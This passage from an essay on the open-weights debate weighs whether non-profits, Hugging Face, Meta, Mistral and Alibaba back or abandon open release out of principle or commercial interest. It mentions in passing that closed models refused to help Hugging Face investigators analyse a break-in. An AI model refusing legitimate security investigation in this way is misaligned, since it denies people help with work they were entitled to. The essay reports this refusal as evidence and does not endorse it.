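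Many people who defend open weights have nothing to sell. EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers who wanted to study large language models that companies would not share. Ai2, a research non-profit in Seattle, publishes the data and code for its Olmo models as well as the weights, which few companies do. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, calls Olmo the leader in open source and complains that many American labs release smaller models under restrictive licences. The campaign would have little reason to criticise those licences if it only wanted to help the industry.

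Some non-profits get money from industry. Nvidia and the National Science Foundation together committed $152 million to Ai2's open models in August 2025. Mozilla gets most of its income from Google, and technology companies pay for much of the Linux Foundation's work. Researchers without corporate funding still have a professional interest in open weights, because some of their experiments are impossible without them. Unlike a company, a university scientist gains nothing from a model's wide commercial adoption, and would be served as well by a safe model as by a dangerous one.

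Companies that profit from open models can still be right about their benefits. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its investigators did need one when closed models refused to help them analyse a break-in. Self-interest is a reason to check a company's claims, and most claims about prices, privacy and control are easy to check. Claims that open release is safe are harder to check, and the companies that make them seldom face consequences when they are wrong.

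### Did positions change when interests did?

Checking whether a company's position changed when its interests did helps to judge the closed labs, but it shows very little about Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz. Both have profited from cheap models throughout the dispute, so neither has had to choose between principle and money.

Meta had to choose whether to publish its best models, and it chose much as a purely commercial company would have. It published its best models while it sold none, then kept its best ones closed when it began selling access. It went back to releasing open weights in August 2026, when its models were behind, and kept Muse Wonder private once it believed it had caught up.

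Safety explains part of this. Zuckerberg said in 2023 that Meta might stop publishing as its systems approached superintelligence, so he had this reservation before it became profitable. A cautious developer would also keep only its strongest model closed. Lambert places Muse Spark Open below Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone could already download, so publishing it probably added little danger. But that makes it harder to explain by safety alone why Meta launched Muse Spark closed in April, because by July it was already saying that it was developing an open version. The most likely explanation is that Meta had both safety and commercial motives, as OpenAI did after 2019.

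Mistral and Alibaba also stopped releasing the weights of their flagship models once they had something valuable to sell, though both continued to publish other models. Openness seems to appeal most to developers who are behind, because they give up less by releasing a model and benefit more from the attention.

Meta's views on regulation changed less than its products. It signed the July letter two weeks after it started charging for Muse Spark, even though restrictions on Chinese open-weight models would by then have removed some of its cheapest competitors. In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that he did not believe restricting foreign open models was "an effective solution", and asked instead for help in making American ones better. The White House had already shelved the restrictions by then, so Meta risked little by opposing them. Amodei had rejected a ban two weeks earlier in much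 the same circumstances, so his statement and Zuckerberg's deserve about equal credit.
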